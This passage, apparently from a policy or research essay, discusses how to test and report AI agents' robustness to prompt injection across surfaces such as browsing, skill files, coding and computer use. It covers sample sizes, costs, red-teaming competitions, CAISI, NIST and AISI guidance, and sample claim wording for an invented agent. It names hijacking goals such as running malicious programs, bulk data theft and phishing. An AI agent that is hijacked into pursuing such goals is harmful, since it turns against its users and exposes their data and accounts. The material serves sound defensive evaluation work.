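A single counterexample refutes the claim that a model robust on one surface is always robust on another, and Saban's results for browsing and skill files arguably provide one. Robustness could still usually carry over. If 20 models with low rates on the tested surfaces all had low rates on the new one, up to 14% of similar models could still fail there (one-sided 95% confidence limit). Some buyers might accept that risk for an agent that can only read public web pages, but not for one with access to a bank account.

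Sakib and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind when they predicted each model's weaker entry point. The 95% interval for their accuracy, 59.6% to 92.3%, is too wide to show that the predictions beat always guessing "tool output". A test across surfaces should therefore include more than their 13 models, especially because surfaces differ more than AgentDojo's suites do.

### Is testing every surface too expensive?

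Developers can reasonably object that this testing costs too much. A test of 40 scenarios on each of four surfaces, with 200 attempts per scenario, requires 32,000 runs for each model, or 64,000 if the tester repeats it with safeguards on. New versions of models and harnesses appear every few months, and either could make the results out of date.

A large company may be able to afford the runs. Saban's automated attacker made 100 short browser runs for about $10. At that price, 64,000 runs would cost $6,400, although long coding tasks could cost many times more. Realistic environments and skilled attackers probably cost more than the runs. The competition held by Nasr and colleagues had $20,000 in prizes and the one held by Dziemian and colleagues had $40,000, not counting running costs. These sums are small for a leading AI developer but could be too much for a university group or a small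 business.

The International Network's guide acknowledges that testers have to balance thoroughness against cost, but it leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

Testers can save money by starting where they expect the highest risk, such as a surface where similar models have failed or where the agent follows instructions written by strangers. If the model does badly there, they can stop early. Ten successful attacks in the first 50 attempts would put the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at about 10%, which is enough to reject a claim that the attack success rate is under 5%, as long as they had planned to check the results at that point.

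A good result on the surface predicted to be riskiest suggests that the others are safe, but only if the prediction was reliable, and the evidence for such predictions is still weak. Sakib and colleagues found a few trial attacks at each entry point a better guide than other companies' results, so a small test on every surface may be a better use of a limited budget than a large test on one.

Developers who have tested an agent on several surfaces can report a separate rate for each, as Anthropic does, without running more tests. Buyers can then look up the surface that matters to them. For example, a buyer who needs an agent only to review code can ignore its computer-use results.

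A developer who can afford to test only coding can still publish a useful claim by limiting it to coding. Cost is a good reason not to test browsing, but it isn't evidence that the agent is robust there.

### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies recommend many parts of a good test, but their guidance is mostly voluntary, and little of it directly covers claims about several surfaces.

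The most relevant advice comes from CAISI and concerns agent hijacking, its term for an attack that makes an agent pursue an outsider's goal. CAISI recommends adapting attacks to the system under test, looking at results for each of the attacker's goals and measuring success over repeated attempts. It also recommends that researchers keep expanding shared tests, and it has added attacks that run malicious programs, steal data in bulk and send personalised phishing emails. But this advice appears in a technical blog post, not a standard, and the post's experiments cover only tool calling with one model.

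CAISI also helped analyse Dziemian and colleagues' competition. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions as a way to find weaknesses in models that already resist known attacks. CAISI plans to use the data to advise on the design of future competitions, which could spread effort more evenly across surfaces.

The International Network's guide recommends that tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. It also recommends measuring each component of a broad ability separately, which is a good reason to give each surface its own rate. However, the guide mainly covers capability tests. It excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers to other sources on the particular difficulties of testing agents, including the work on reliability by Rabanser and colleagues. The guide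 notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show external validity, meaning that test results also hold in real conditions. That requirement would be hard to meet for a claim about an untested surface.

NIST has two broader drafts in progress. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft on choosing, running and reporting automated tests of language models and agents, in January 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* introduced AI 200-2 in August 2026. That draft describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own purposes, and comments on it closed on 6 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has also asked companies how they measure and improve the security of their agents, which suggests that it doesn't regard the methods as settled.

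The UK's AISI has contributed mainly by helping to run tests. Besides the red-teaming with CAISI, it sponsored Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The UK government's Inspect Evals library also includes AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, which measures how useful an agent is and how well it resists attack.

### Wording the claim

Suppose a developer has tested an agent called Alder in coding and browsing. The name and figures are invented. The developer might be tempted to write:

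> Alder is robust to prompt injection, with an attack success rate below 1%.

The sentence doesn't say which surfaces the developer tested, who attacked the agent or how often they could try. A customer could easily take it to cover an Alder agent that operates a desktop. A better version would be:

> We tested Alder 2.1 for indirect prompt injection in coding and browsing, with safeguards off. On each surface, automated and human attackers who could adapt to its responses made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios they had not practised on. In coding, 0.4% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 3 of 40 scenarios (95% interval for similar scenarios: 2% to 20%). In browsing, 0.9% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 9 of 40 scenarios (95% interval: 11% to 38%). Without attacks, Alder completed 88% of coding tasks and 81% of browsing tasks. The coding tests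 did not include third-party skill files. We have not tested Alder in computer use or tool calling and make no claim about its robustness there.
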